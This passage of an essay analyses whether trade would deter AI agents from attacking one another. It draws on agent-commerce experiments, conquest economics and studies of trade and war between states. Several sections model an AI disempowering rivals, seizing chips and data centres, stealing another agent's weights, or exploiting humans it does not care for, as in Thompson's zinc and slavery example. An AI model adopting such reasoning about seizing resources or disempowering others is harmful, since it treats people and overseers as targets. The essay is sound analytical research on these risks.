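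Applying Teece's measure to AI agents shows which costs copying removes. Suppose that moving a process to a new factory costs human firms 100. They spend 10 on documents, 50 on experienced engineers who teach the new staff, and 40 on trial runs with the new equipment. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

Two agents that can run the same model would save nearly all of the 50, because copying the seller's weights transfers even the skills that nobody could have explained. They would still have to pay for most of the trial runs, because a new furnace heats unevenly in its own way and the copied agent has never used it.

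Some of the saving may also disappear if the agents differ:

- **Hardware:** A program written for one kind of chip may run slowly on another or not run at all, and a model trained to control one robot arm may handle a different one badly.
- **Data:** The seller's method may rely on years of records that the buyer doesn't have.
- **Context:** An agent that has managed a factory for five years may know which suppliers deliver late and which customers will wait.

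Of these, data and context are usually files too. An engineer often can't hand over all of her skill even if she wants to, whereas an agent's owner usually could hand over its records and memory but might prefer not to. Much of the knowledge that is tacit in people would therefore be copyable but secret in agents, and it would keep agents dependent on one another only while it stayed secret.

Differences in hardware are harder to remove, but most of the work of adapting a method to new equipment is done only once. After finishing its trial runs, a buyer no longer needs the seller unless the equipment keeps changing and the seller remains better at adjusting it.

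An agent may also lack the skill to use information it already has. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 AI models money to buy data for financial research. On one question, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Luna each spent $0.0075 on the same price data. GLM scored 87 out of 100, while Luna scored 0 because the prices it reported failed a required check. A person might need years of training to close such a gap, but Luna's user could close this one by switching to GLM.

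### What AI agents buy and sell today

Agents already trade rival goods, at least when people ask them to. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees. The agents made 186 deals without human intervention, worth just over $4,000 in total. The goods included a snowboard, a bag of ping-pong balls and a broken folding bicycle.

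The agents' skill affected the prices. In parallel runs that varied the models, Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same items for $3.64 more on average than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and it sold the broken bicycle for $65, compared with Haiku's $38. A seller using Haiku could remove that disadvantage by switching to Opus, but a buyer who wanted a bicycle still needed someone who had one. The experiment doesn't show what agents would choose to trade on their own, because Anthropic had asked its employees which of their belongings they might sell.

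Chen and colleagues measured how much models spent on data and computing to answer 76 research questions. Inference made up between 58.4% and 99.9% of spending, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5.2, which gave the best answers, spent an average of $0.0068 per question on data and $2.20 on inference, more than 300 times as much. GPT-6 Luna spent $0.0107 on data and $0.0150 on inference.

These figures suggest that an agent doing research might depend more on machine time than on information. But the experiment limited how much the models could spend on data, often to a few cents a question. The price of inference also covers more than rival inputs, since it includes whatever the developer charges for its model. And Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which runs the service the models used to buy inference.

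In separate tests with simulated sellers, some models paid for data they already had. When a seller asked for a second payment, the models paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed to all nine. Having a copy makes a buyer independent of the seller only if the buyer keeps track of what it has. Repeat sales caused by failing to do so are presumably temporary.

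The best records of payments outside experiments come from x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for individual web requests with digital dollars. Researchers can count these payments because they appear on public blockchains. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million on one blockchain, Base, between September 2025 and June 2026.

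About 85% of the payments went from a wallet to itself or circulated within a group of linked wallets, so they were not trade between independent parties. At most $20.3 million could have been genuine trade, and Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 from apparently independent payers to services in the main public catalogue. The catalogue advertised 25,163 services on Base, but these belonged to only 811 recipients, of which 249 had ever earned $10.

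*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 11.6 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days ending in early August 2026. The payments totaled $639,049, an average of about 5.5 cents each. The paper did not try to separate genuine payments from circular ones.

Neither study breaks down its total by what the agents bought. Agents use x402 to pay for data, computing and other online services, but the blockchain shows only a transfer of money. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the request for the product happens off the blockchain, and that the payment looks the same as any other authorised transfer of the same currency. Researchers would need the sellers' records to learn what agents are buying.

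| Evidence | What agents bought | Type of good | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Personal belongings | Rival | Just over $4,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, Fable 5.2 | Data | Copyable | $0.0068 a question |
| Chen and colleagues, Fable 5.2 | Inference | Mostly machine time and the use of a model | $2.20 a question |
| Ling and colleagues | Online services | Unknown | $44.1 million, of which $0.19 million to $20.3 million may be independent |
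| Jin and colleagues | Online services | Unknown | $639,049 in 30 days |

Nobody yet knows whether AI agents trade mainly in information. Even if compute turned out to be their largest expense, they might not depend much on any one provider. TokenBank describes agents that use several providers and switch among models, but it adds that the services are not interchangeable because they differ in price, speed and reliability.

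Agents that sell rival goods may also be unreliable partners. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a market in which five AI agents sold a product. When each customer compared three sellers, agents running on Gemini 3 Flash cut their prices below cost and 87% of them went bankrupt, while no agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt. The prospect of future trade does less to deter an attack if the seller is likely to go bankrupt.

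### Trade between the stars

The premise that almost all trade is in information fits best where moving anything else is too expensive. Hickman (2018), in *Potential Issues for Interplanetary and Interstellar Trade*, argues that the distances and times involved in space would limit all or nearly all trade to intangible goods. Marginal Revolution's *How easy would it be to trade with aliens?* (2008), which discusses an earlier version of his argument, gives digital entertainment and scientific information as examples. It also repeats his caution that transatlantic trade probably seemed just as fanciful to merchants in Renaissance Europe.

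In an article written in 1978, Krugman (2010) assumed that starships would carry ordinary cargo, and asked how to calculate interest on goods in transit when the length of the voyage depends on who measures it. Hickman's traders avoid this problem because they send only messages, but they would struggle to share a currency or to enforce a debt or copyright against a civilisation 20 light-years away.

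Distance would also weaken the threat of lost trade. Suppose two civilisations 20 light-years apart steadily send each other discoveries, and one launches an attack that travels at almost the speed of light. The attack takes 20 years to arrive, and the victim's last messages take another 20 years to reach the attacker. The attacker therefore loses only the discoveries that would have arrived more than 40 years after the launch.

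At a discount rate of 5% a year, those later discoveries make up e^(−2), or about 14%, of the stream's value on the day of the launch. A civilisation that discounted the future at only 0.1% a year would lose 96% of the value. But the stream itself might not be worth much, because every discovery would be at least 20 years old on arrival. It would help only a civilisation that had not made the same discovery in the meantime. (On the other hand, an attack over such a distance would presumably be expensive and bring back very little.)

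Civilisations that exchanged only information would each have to supply their own energy, materials and machines, so they could trade for centuries without depending on each other for these. AI agents on Earth would trade only in information if they were just as self-sufficient. Agents that still rented chips or bought electricity from one another would lose those supplies, as well as information, if trade stopped.

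## What an attacker can take from a knowledge economy

An agent that rents chips from others would lose access to them if trade stopped, but a strong enough agent might take the chips by force. Salib and Goldstein's game fixes the gain from attack at 5,000, whatever the victim owns. In practice, the gain depends on what the victim has and how much of it would still be useful after the attack, and copying affects both.

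### Why conquest may pay less than it used to

*The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks, 1999) argued that conquering an advanced country brings in much less than it once did, even before counting the cost of the war. Brooks was responding to Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), which argued that a ruthless conqueror can still profit from an industrial society. Brooks accepted that occupied people may not resist much, but he thought the gains would still be low because of four changes in how rich countries produce.

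Much of a knowledge economy's wealth depends on what its people know. The most skilled may flee a conqueror, and machines shipped home may be of little use without the workers trained to run them. Investors stop funding risky projects, because an invader can't credibly promise not to confiscate the proceeds. The conqueror also has to watch its new subjects, which discourages innovation. Engineers are harder to watch than labourers, since a supervisor can't easily tell whether someone is shirking or thinking about a difficult problem.

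Companies have also spread production across many countries. A conqueror that captures a transmission factory does not get the engines or body panels, which come from elsewhere. It could sell the transmissions, but carmakers would look for a safer supplier. Money can also leave the country electronically. By the time Iraqi forces searched the computers in Kuwait City in 1990, the cash in the bank accounts had already gone abroad.

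Third, companies increasingly develop technology in alliances with foreign companies. A conqueror may capture only one partner's part of the work, and the other partners may then withdraw. The conqueror may even destroy a company that companies in its own country rely on.

Finally, foreign investment has become easier, so a state can buy what it might once have conquered. By 1989, a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations were subsidiaries of American companies. Brooks thought this helped explain why the United States did not want to conquer Canada.

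Brooks considered none of these arguments decisive on its own, and he admitted that there were too few cases for a strong test. The only conquest of fairly advanced economies after 1945 was the Soviet occupation of Eastern Europe. It seems to have paid badly, since a 1988 report put Soviet subsidies to these allies at $17 billion a year. But Eastern Europe lagged far behind the West and had barely experienced several of the changes Brooks described.

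### When the knowledge is in files

Brooks's argument about knowledge is much weaker for AI agents, because an attacker can copy their skills without persuading anyone to work for it. An agent's owner can send its weights abroad faster than any engineer could leave, but the original remains, so the owner must also delete or encrypt every copy left in the country before the attacker arrives.

An attacker that captures machines doesn't need their old workers if it can run its own agents on them. It can replace frightened investors in the same way if it has the chips and electricity to do the research itself. It would have trouble supervising a captured agent, which might hide sabotage in its work. The attacker could avoid this by using copies of its own agent, provided they were nearly as good.

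Spreading out production protects physical goods better than files. An attacker that seizes a data centre does not get the factory that makes replacement chips, but it may find a complete method on a single drive, unless the owner has split an encrypted copy among several providers. Alliances also give some protection, because an attacker that captures one partner learns what the others have already shared but not what they will discover later.

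AI agents can still buy instead of conquering if they can own property, trust the law to protect it, and find owners who are willing to sell.

### Theft, seizure and denial

An agent might attack to get a copy of what its victim knows, to take things that only one party can use, or to stop a rival from using an advantage. Copying affects these motives differently:

| Motive | What the victim loses | Effect of copying |
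|---|---|---|
| Theft of knowledge | Exclusive use of the knowledge | The attacker does not need conquest |
| Seizure of chips, energy or land | The things themselves | The attacker can run its own agents on what it takes |
| Denial of an advantage | The ability to use what it knows | Knowledge is hard to destroy, so the attacker aims at machines |

A thief can gain a lot from industrial espionage without an invasion. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) studied the information that East German informants in the West sent home between 1970 and 1989. They estimate that without it, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Most of the gain came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information.

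An agent that can steal another agent's ideas has less reason to conquer it, but also has less trade to lose by attacking. Theft can even make seizure more worthwhile, because captured machines are worth more to an attacker that already has the victim's methods, as in the battery and sensor example.

Automation may also make seizure more profitable. In a rich country today, most income comes from people's work. An invader that kills people or drives them out loses most of that income, and those who stay are hard to control. If AI agents come to do nearly all the work for little more than the cost of running them, most income will go to the owners of land, energy and machines. An invader could take this property more easily than it could take people's work, and could put its own agents in charge of it.

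Suppose that a country earns 100 a year, and that a conqueror could keep all the income from property but only a fifth of the income from people's work. (These figures are only an illustration.)

| | Income from work | Income from property | Conqueror's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 70 | 30 | 44 |
| After automation | 10 | 90 | 92 |

The conqueror would also lose less trade, because its own agents could use the captured property to make whatever it used to buy from the victims. So automation can both raise the gain from attack and reduce the harm from losing a trading partner. Chips may become an especially attractive target. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI in effect turns capital into labour, so a nation's power may depend on how many advanced chips it has.

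Captured property would lose some of its value. Land and mineral deposits would mostly survive a war, but defenders could wreck their chips before giving them up, and the chip maker could refuse to supply the attacker with spare parts.

Another reason for restraint, according to Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights*, is that everyone fears being next if violent expropriation becomes normal, which makes it unattractive even when it is easy. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi proposes giving AIs property rights so that they come to rely on the property system and have a reason not to undermine it. These incentives would restrain an agent that might one day be a victim itself. They would do less to restrain an agent too strong for anyone to rob, or a group of strong agents that respected one another's property but not that of weaker agents.

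An attacker can deny a rival the use of knowledge without acquiring anything. Once two rivals know the same method, neither can take it back, but each may earn more if the other can no longer use it, as with the manufacturers in Nakayama's model. It may be easy to destroy the machines that run the method, although destroying every copy of it would be difficult.

Iran deliberately targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, during the 2026 war, and debris from a downed drone damaged another in Bahrain, according to *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which points out that cheap drones can threaten very expensive sites. Six months later, Amazon's cloud business announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates, as Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Its Bahrain region was effectively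 offline. Customers with copies elsewhere would still have had their data, but backups could not replace the lost machines. Iran gained no computing power from the strikes, so an attacker that wanted the chips would have had to fight quite differently.

An agent may also attack to stop a rival from getting ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that states have gone to war before to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They give several reasons to doubt that the United States or China would do this over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to end the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But Rendall et al. think either country might take the risk if it saw that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

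Trade does little to restrain an agent that expects a rival to crush it, because the agent will not value future trade with that rival. Theft may help here. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage would make any lead short-lived, in which case the follower could steal the leader's advantage instead of bombing it. The leader could also try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that making them more confident that the leader would not trample them might be enough to avert a preventive war.

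### Output that does not exist yet

An attacker cannot steal what its victim has not yet made. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) uses this fact to argue that even a very powerful AI with no concern for humans might pay for what it wants. In his example, the AI wants zinc that belongs to humans, who cannot punish the AI or escape from it.

If the AI expects to stay in control, it may take only part of the zinc each year. Let S be what it gets by taking everything once, s what it gets in each later year when people have little reason to produce, and T what it gets each year by taking a moderate share. With a discount factor of d, it prefers the moderate share if

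d(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20, d must be at least 0.5. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, and expects a patient owner to provide food, healthcare and education to the extent that these raise output. This would keep the enslaved people alive, but the owner would take their output without paying them.

His last case is closer to trade. The AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no reason to leave some for later. The game has three steps:

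1. Humans produce either a large amount of zinc or only enough for themselves.
2. The AI steals the zinc, trades for it or ignores the humans. If humans have produced only enough for themselves, trading means paying in advance.
3. If the AI has paid in advance, humans make the zinc and deliver it. If they don't, the AI takes whatever they have.

Thompson ranks the payoffs but doesn't give numbers. The numbers below fit his ranking, with the AI's payoff listed first. Here *b* is the present value to the AI of receiving 1 at delivery.

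| Humans produce | AI steals | AI trades | AI ignores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large amount | 10, −8 | 6, 5 | 3, 4 |
| Enough for themselves | 1, −1 | 6*b*, 5 | 3, 1 |

If humans produce a large amount, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough for themselves, the AI gets 1 from stealing and 3 from ignoring them. Paying them in advance gives the AI 6*b*, which is at least as good as ignoring them if *b* is at least 0.5. Humans therefore keep their stocks low, and a sufficiently patient AI pays them to produce more. In general, *b* must be at least the AI's payoff from ignoring humans divided by its payoff from trade.

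The model assumes that humans will deliver the zinc, because otherwise the AI would come back and take their small stock. But its payoffs leave out the work that humans would save by not making it. If avoiding that work is worth more to them than what they would lose to the AI, they should take the payment and make no zinc. To get the zinc, the AI would then need a harsher punishment, or humans would need to care about being paid again.

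Thompson adapted the model from Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), which describes trade in late nineteenth-century west central Africa. Armed caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, travelled to villages to get ivory, rubber and beeswax, and were often strong enough to steal them. Villagers kept their stocks low and asked to be paid in advance. The traders then sometimes waited months or years for delivery, which gave them a reason to protect the villagers who owed them goods.

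Leeson found that this worked poorly when the traders wanted slaves. A village could keep its stock of rubber low by leaving it in the forest, but it could not do the same with people. Such credit appears rarely in records from the first half of the century and often in those from the second half, as the slave trade declined and trade in other goods grew. The traders could also enforce a debt by taking people. When a chief could not repay one trader, the trader took ten men and ten goats.

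### Old ideas and future ones

An attacker cannot steal a discovery that nobody has made yet. Suppose a research agent finds four ideas a year, and a stronger agent pays 5 for each idea and gets 10 from using it. The stronger agent gains 20 a year, which is worth 400 today at a discount rate of 5%. If an attack would end the research, the stronger agent would lose this 400 and gain only the finished ideas it had not yet bought. Each is worth 10, so the attack would be worthwhile only if there were more than 40 of them, which is over ten years' work.

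A research agent can therefore protect itself by selling each idea soon after finding it instead of stockpiling ideas in secret. An agent that has stopped making discoveries can't protect itself this way. It may still earn well by hosting an old method, but an attacker that captured the method could run it without the agent.

Even an active researcher is more exposed than the zinc producers. It may have notes, data and half-finished results worth stealing. Its customers also can't inspect an idea before it exists, so paying in advance brings back the disclosure paradox. A buyer can weigh zinc on delivery, whereas a researcher might deliver something of little use and claim it had done its best. The buyer could reduce this risk by paying for a little research at a time.

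The figure of 400 also holds only if the stronger agent could not soon make the same discoveries itself. If it could, a smaller stock of secrets would make an attack worthwhile.

### Copying the producer

A producer's threat to stop producing fails if the attacker can take the producer. According to Brooks, the Soviet Union took many German scientists after the Second World War, but it had to physically move each one, and each could work in only one place. An attacker that steals a research agent's weights can run as many copies as its chips allow without disturbing the original.

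In Thompson's game, a stolen copy raises what the AI gets by ignoring the humans. Suppose the producers are research agents instead of humans, and running a stolen copy would bring the attacker 5.4 after paying for the machines. The attacker would then pay the original in advance only if *b* were at least 0.9, up from 0.5. If the copy brought in 6 or more, the attacker would not pay in advance no matter how patient it was.

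How much a copy brings in depends on several things:

- **What the files contain:** A copy may discover little without the original's laboratory, instruments or private data.
- **The cost of running it:** An attacker that had to spend 8 on computing to find an idea worth 10 would do better to buy the idea for 5.
- **Whether the copy cooperates:** A copy with the original's goals might refuse to work or produce false results. But the attacker could restore it from a saved file and try again, or retrain it, and would need only one version that worked well.
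- **How fast the original improves:** A stolen copy has only the skills that the original had on the day of the theft. If the original keeps learning from sources that the attacker lacks, its new ideas will still be worth buying.

Even an imperfect copy helps the attacker bargain, because the attacker will not pay more for an idea than it would cost to have the copy find it. If the copy is good enough to replace the original, the original can no longer protect itself by threatening to stop working. But the original still has chips that the attacker could use and knows things that the attacker may not want anyone else to know.

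## Evidence from trade and conflict between states

AI agents have not traded for long enough to show whether trade keeps them from attacking one another. States have traded and fought for centuries, and political scientists have compared many pairs of them. These comparisons can test whether the prospect of losing trade makes states less likely to fight, and whether the effect depends on which goods are traded.

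### Does more trade mean less conflict?

Heavy trade between countries might cause peace or result from it. *Butterfly effects in global trade* (2023), which uses 60 years of data, finds that border disputes and military disputes each reduce trade between the countries involved. A simple comparison of trade and conflict would therefore overstate how much trade reduces conflict.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, deal with this problem by looking for changes in trade that had nothing to do with politics. Between 1962 and 2014, air transport improved relative to shipping, which should have helped trade most between countries where the air route is much shorter than the sea route. They find that the extra trade made military conflict less likely and less intense. According to *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an analysis from the Washington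 think tank CSIS, doubling the trade between two countries cuts their probability of military conflict by roughly 30%, for example from 2% to about 1.4%.

Feng and colleagues report that their result holds after checks for many other explanations. But planes carry people as well as goods, so some of the effect could still come from the tourists, students and managers who travelled on the same routes. Trade in files between AI agents would not involve any such travel.

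Effects may also vary widely around the 30% average. Brooks, in *The Political Economy of Security* (2026), examines sixteen ways economic factors affect wars between states, civil wars and terrorism. He finds that trade, economic development and globalised manufacturing sometimes help keep the peace and sometimes harm it. The kind of goods traded may explain part of this variation. Goenner (2010), in *From toys to warships*, gives the example of an American proposal to sell Saudi Arabia $20 billion of weapons over ten years, which may affect relations differently from selling the same value of toys.

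### Partners that are hard to replace

If dependence matters more than volume, trade should restrain countries most when they would struggle to replace each other. Crescenzi (2003), in *Economic Exit, Interdependence, and Conflict*, starts with a game between a challenger and a target:

1. The challenger demands something, such as a piece of territory, and threatens to end trade if it does not get it. Or it keeps quiet.
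2. The target gives in or refuses.
3. If the target refuses, the challenger ends the trade, or backs down and loses face.
4. If the challenger has ended the trade, the target gives in or the dispute turns military.

Let V be the value of the territory to each side, p the challenger's chance of winning a military conflict, and c the cost of fighting to each side. The challenger will not risk a fight if its exit cost is above pV − c. The target will give in if its exit cost is above (1 − p)V − c. Suppose the territory is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning, and fighting costs each side 20. Both thresholds are then 30:

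| Target's exit cost | Challenger's exit cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 30 | Any | The challenger makes its demand and the target gives in |
| Below 30 | Above 30 | The challenger keeps quiet |
| Below 30 | Below 30 | The dispute turns military |

A target with a high exit cost gives in only if it believes the challenger's threat to end the trade and fight. A challenger with an exit cost of 40 would lose 10 on average by carrying out this threat, so it would do so only if it would lose more than 10 by backing down.

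The model implies that dependence can cause more threats and fewer fights, and that no fixed amount of dependence is always enough to prevent a fight. If the territory were worth 1,000, both thresholds would rise to 480, and exit costs that used to prevent a fight would no longer do so.

Crescenzi tested this on seven rich democracies, using records of political events from 1966 to 1992. He left out the pair of France and Italy and counted every other pair twice, once with each country as the challenger, which gave him 40 cases. He measured exit cost by multiplying a country's share of trade with its partner by how little its imports from that partner respond to price. A country that keeps buying when prices rise presumably has trouble finding a substitute.

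When the target had higher exit costs, the challenger was more likely to use low-level pressure, such as demands and sanctions, and less likely to threaten or use military force. The table uses his estimates for military threats and force from the version that includes only the target's exit costs. His index of how hard imports are to replace is 1.5 in the middle column and 2.5 in the last.

| Target's share of trade with the challenger | Chance of military threats or force, imports easier to replace | Same chance, imports harder to replace |
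|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19% | 37% |
| 10% | 96% | 42% |

Hard-to-replace imports are associated with a much lower chance of military threats between countries that trade heavily with each other, but with a higher estimated chance between countries that trade little. The estimated chance is lowest for pairs whose trade is small and easy to replace, perhaps because they have less to do with each other and so less to quarrel about.

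The challenger's own exit costs had no clear effect on its use of military threats or force. This fits poorly with the commercial-peace argument, which depends on what an attacker would lose. But 40 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect, and none of these countries went to war with each other during the period. Crescenzi also reduced each case's 27 years of relations to the single worst event. Each case counts equally, although the United States and Japan had more than 700 recorded observations and Canada and Germany had records for only 5 days.

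Donahue, Williams and Crescenzi (2021) use a much larger sample in *Unsettled Borders in a Market Context*, a working draft. The sample covers countries that share a border or lie within 400 miles of each other by sea, and includes trade data on 1,396 kinds of product from 1962 to 2001. They expected high exit costs to encourage territorial claims, because a country has less to fear from provoking a neighbour that would lose heavily by breaking off trade.

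On their exit-cost scale, which reaches about 40, they estimate that a 10-point rise multiplies the odds of a new territorial claim by about 2.6. In existing disputes, the same rise cuts the odds of a settlement attempt by about a third and has no clear effect on military escalation. Hard-to-replace trade is again associated with more political friction, but this time there is no sign that it prevents violence.

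The main example in the draft by Donahue and colleagues gives their argument only weak support. Greece and Turkey tried several times to settle their dispute over the Aegean Sea when their exit costs were falling. But both countries' exit costs stayed between about −0.06 and 0, and Donahue and colleagues estimate that a fall across that whole range would raise the odds of a settlement attempt by only about a quarter of one percent.

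The measure may also treat large trades as if they were irreplaceable. It gives most weight to products that some pairs of countries trade heavily and others hardly at all. Crude oil dominates the most important pattern in the results, although an oil exporter that loses one customer can often sell to another. In an earlier draft, Donahue and colleagues (2020) explain that they left the figures in dollars to avoid hiding the importance of products with large trade volumes. The measure also counts only the revenue an exporter would lose, not what the importer would lose. For knowledge, the importer's loss matters most, because a copy removes that loss.

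### When only one side depends on the other

An agent that trades algorithms for electricity can depend heavily on a partner that no longer needs it. In Polachek and Xiang's bargaining model, one-sided dependence still makes war less likely, though it gives the dependent side a worse deal. By contrast, Peterson (2014), in *Dyadic Trade, Exit Costs, and Conflict*, concludes that conflict is more likely when one country has high exit costs and its partner has low ones. As the partner's exit costs rise, the first country's exit costs add less to the risk of conflict, and eventually they reduce it.

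Peterson connects this result with the spoils of conquest. A country that can get something only from its partner has more reason to seize it, and the partner would lose little by refusing to supply it. The agent that needed electricity might likewise have more reason to seize a power station.

To measure exit costs, Peterson estimated how supply and demand respond to price in each country, using trade data that begin in 1972. But he used broad product groups, one of which combines tungsten ore with copper ore, precious metals and steel scrap. This grouping treats the materials as substitutes, although a factory that lost its supply of one could not use another.

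Gartzke and Westerwinter (2016), in *The complex structure of commercial peace*, also find that trade reduces conflict less when dependence is unequal. They argue that a country cannot use the same dependence both to coerce its partner and to show determination, because cutting off trade it hardly needs would hurt it too little to be a convincing signal. If both sides would lose heavily, cutting off trade is a clearer signal, and they may settle without fighting.

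Interdependence can therefore replace military disputes with milder ones. Gartzke and Westerwinter find more non-military conflict in such cases, as Crescenzi did among rich democracies. Governments seem to have been doing this recently. *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, which tracks hostility between countries month by month, finds that the share involving sanctions and related tensions has nearly doubled over the past decade, when each pair of countries is weighted by its trade. Agents that depended on one another might similarly often threaten to cut off each other's access.

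Gartzke and Westerwinter find that a country's wider trade network can strengthen or weaken the effects of its dependence on any one partner. A third country may offer a substitute, as Brazil did for Chinese soybean importers. That country may also have its own reasons to want the other two to stay at peace.

Trade could reduce conflict without creating dependence. Han Dorussen and Hugh Ward treat trade networks as channels for information between countries. If traders learn what another country wants and can do, their government is less likely to misjudge that country. On this view, a sale of knowledge might help keep the peace even if the buyer never needed the seller again. AI agents could gain less from this, since they can send each other messages without trading. But an agent might still learn something from a purchase that it would not learn from a message, because a buyer that pays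 for a method probably intends to use it.

### Goods that make a partner stronger

Trade between the United States and China was 3.6 times its 1980 level in 1990 and more than 100 times that level in 2010, but tensions rose. If every doubling of trade cut the risk of conflict by 30%, a hundredfold increase would cut it by about 90%. Zeng (2024) argues in *Microchips and sneakers* that trade can also strengthen a country enough to make fighting worthwhile.

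War interrupts trade temporarily, but a country can keep what it wins for much longer. Suppose a war would interrupt trade worth 10 a year for five years but win a settlement worth 3 a year forever. At a discount rate of 5%, the lost trade is worth about 44 and the settlement 60. A country too weak to impose such a settlement now might be able to after years of trade have made it stronger. Its partner can foresee this, and neither can reliably promise to respect the present arrangement later.

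Zeng tested this on a group of strategic rivals and major powers, using network analysis to estimate how well each country could turn its gains from trade into military power. Unless one country is far stronger than the other, trade in strategic goods can promote peace when the weaker country is poor at turning its gains into power. As the weaker country gets better at this, the effect can disappear.

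The exact pattern is uncertain. In an earlier conference version, Zeng found that trade was most dangerous when the two sides' abilities to exploit it fell in a middle range, and that it could be calming at either extreme. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* finds that governments' regulation of goods with both military and civilian uses, such as semiconductors and drones, responds to changes in security, as does trade in those goods. If governments stop selling chips to countries they expect to fight, chip sales will look better for peace than they are.

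Zeng's argument applies more strongly to knowledge than to chips, because chips wear out. A country that has learned a better way to make weapons gives up future purchases if it fights, but it keeps the military advantage it got from past ones. Camacho and colleagues raised a similar worry in their model of technology transfer, that a lagging country could use a new method to arm itself.

### Countries that sell the same things

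Copying can also turn partners into competitors. Once the battery maker and the sensor maker had exchanged methods, each could supply both goods to anyone. In *From economic competition to military combat*, Chatagnier and Kavaklı (2017) compared countries' exports across nearly 1,300 product categories from 1962 to 2000 to see whether countries that export similar goods fight more.

They found that such countries are more likely to fight, even after accounting for the trade between them. Bocconi University, where Kavaklı was teaching, reports that the chance of some kind of conflict rises from 10% to 25%. If this applied to agents, exchanging methods could weaken peace both by removing the agents' need for each other and by making them compete for customers.

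The effect is stronger for manufactured goods than for farm and mining products. This fits the idea that shared knowledge creates rivals, since two countries that export cars must both know how to make them, whereas two countries may both export oil because of their geology. However, the study does not show whether the countries copied each other, learned from a third country or developed the same industries separately. Countries with similar factories may also have similar armies, and so be more evenly matched.

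Chatagnier and Kavaklı suspect that lobbying explains most of the effect. An industry that faces foreign competition can push its government towards confrontation, gain customers if its rival suffers, and leave the rest of the country to pay for the conflict. If Chatagnier and Kavaklı are right, the risk of conflict depends on how a country makes decisions as well as on what it sells.

### The missing evidence on ideas

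None of these studies isolates trade in ideas, licences or software. The product categories in *Unsettled Borders* include tungsten ore, aircraft parts and gramophones, all physical goods. Some contain a great deal of knowledge, but an importer that buys a jet engine does not learn how to make one, so it has to come back for spare parts and the next engine. Camacho and colleagues did use data on cross-border patents, but they studied how conflict affects the transfer of technology, not whether the transfer affects conflict.

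Researchers could compare countries' licence payments with their record of conflict, but they might easily misread the result because the data don't distinguish yearly payments for a method the buyer already has from yearly payments for hosted use. Only a buyer of hosted use would lose anything if relations broke down. A study that treated both kinds of payment as signs of equal dependence would probably underestimate the effect of hosted use and overestimate the effect of selling copies.

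A better test would follow the same pairs of countries before and after the buyer received a working copy. If the commercial-peace argument is right, restraint should weaken after the transfer, unless the countries still had other things to trade. The researcher would also have to account for countries' preference for sharing technology with partners they already trust, which could make the transfers look safer than they are.

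### From states to AI agents

Even a perfect study of ideas traded between states would leave much uncertain about AI agents, because in most countries firms do the trading and governments decide whether to fight. An exporter that loses a foreign market may lobby hard for peace, while an industry that would gain from a rival's ruin may lobby for conflict. Donahue and colleagues point out that the political damage to a leader depends on which industries lose money and how much they lose.

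An agent that traded and fought for itself would take both the gains and the losses. It might respond to lost trade more consistently than a government does, since no lobby could push it into a war that left it worse off overall. But if an agent acted for a company, the gains and losses could again fall to different parties, because the company might profit from an attack while others suffered the damage.

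Copying has also been much slower among states. In the decades studied, a country that learned how a rival made a product still had to build factories and train workers before it could stop importing it. Dependence changed so gradually that Crescenzi could use a single figure for each country's reliance on imports from a partner across the 27 years he studied. The economist who estimated those figures had found no change in them between 1973 and 1984. An AI agent's dependence on a partner can end when it receives a file. In yearly data, the sale of the file, the loss of restraint and the attack could all fall within the same observation.

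Cause and effect would be even harder to separate among agents. A state that expects a conflict needs time to find new suppliers and rewrite its export rules, so researchers can sometimes see trade fall before the fighting starts. Two agents that became suspicious of each other could stop trading within seconds, so they might trade peacefully until just before a conflict. It would then look as if trade had failed to restrain them, when both had already stopped expecting more trade.

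Many of the states in these studies had other reasons to avoid war. Crescenzi's seven countries were all democracies, and he lists alliances among the reasons serious conflict between them was unlikely. Trade may work well as a small addition to such restraints, but agents with no shared institutions and little protection against a first strike would have to rely on it much more.

The studies also deal mostly with limited conflicts, such as threats, border clashes and territorial claims. A state that seizes a piece of land can hope to resume trade with its neighbour in a few years, so it risks only a few years' gains from trade. In Salib and Goldstein's game, an attack disempowers the victim permanently, so the attacker loses everything the victim might later have sold it. That could deter an agent much more strongly than losing a few years' trade deters a state, provided the agent still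 expected to need what its partner would produce.
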